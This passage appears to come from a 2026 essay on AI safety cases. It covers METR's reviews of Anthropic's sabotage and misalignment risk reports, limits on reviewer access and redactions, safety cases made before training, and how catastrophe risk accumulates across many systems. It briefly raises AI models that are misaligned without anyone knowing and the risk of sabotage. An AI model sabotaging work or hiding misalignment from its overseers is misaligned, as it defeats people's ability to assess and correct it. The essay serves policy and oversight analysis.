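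METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the first ratings, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was more critical of the February report's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low, saying in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By August, Anthropic rated that risk "low". In November, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but METR thought it plausible that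 these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra went further after reading a longer METR investigation. It looked to her as if Anthropic's systems had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

METR could therefore agree with a rating and still reject part of the reasoning behind it. Anyone using the strength of arguments as a measure of risk should record agreement with the rating separately from agreement with the reasoning, because a developer may have rated this year's models correctly by a method that will fail on next year's.

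Reviewers depend on the companies for access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the misalignment argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the investigation of automated research, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company then redacted the most important evidence, which one of its co-founders said could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see, and critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company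 whose cooperation it needs.

Anthropic has since said that it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment argument. This review may catch ordinary mistakes in reasoning, but it is least useful if Claude is misaligned and nobody knows, which is the situation the argument is about.

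Cotra's essay explains that better access won't be enough, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. A reviewer can only say whether a loosely worded argument seems reasonable, and two reviewers may mean different things by "reasonable".

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before training runs. The earlier timing makes sense because some of the year's incidents happened during internal tests, before any decision about release. But a developer can't test a system that it hasn't trained, so it would have to predict the system's abilities from earlier models and argue that its safeguards would hold even if the system turned out more capable than predicted. Anthropic lists one limitation of its own misalignment argument as the possibility that models'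 capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. That possibility would be a serious objection to a safety case made before training.

One advantage of using safety cases as a measure is that they would contain predictions people could check within months. Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will solve no more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 70%. The argument has visibly failed without anyone being harmed. If three out of twenty safety cases contained a failed prediction about capabilities, reviewers could no longer assume a 2% chance that the next argument was unsound. Checking these predictions would give the formula by Ord and colleagues a record of how often this kind of argument is wrong, which it now lacks for AI.

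### What a case for one system leaves out

A strong safety case for one system is not evidence about the systems of developers who don't write safety cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several developers, in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the assessment still leaves out any developer that would have refused.

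Some dangers don't come from any particular system. Competition may push every developer to release earlier, and governments may come to depend on AI they no longer understand. Every developer could truthfully show that its own model makes little difference to either problem.

Small risks also add up across systems. If developers released twenty systems in a year and each carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 2%. With forty releases it would be about 4%, even if each safety case were just as strong.
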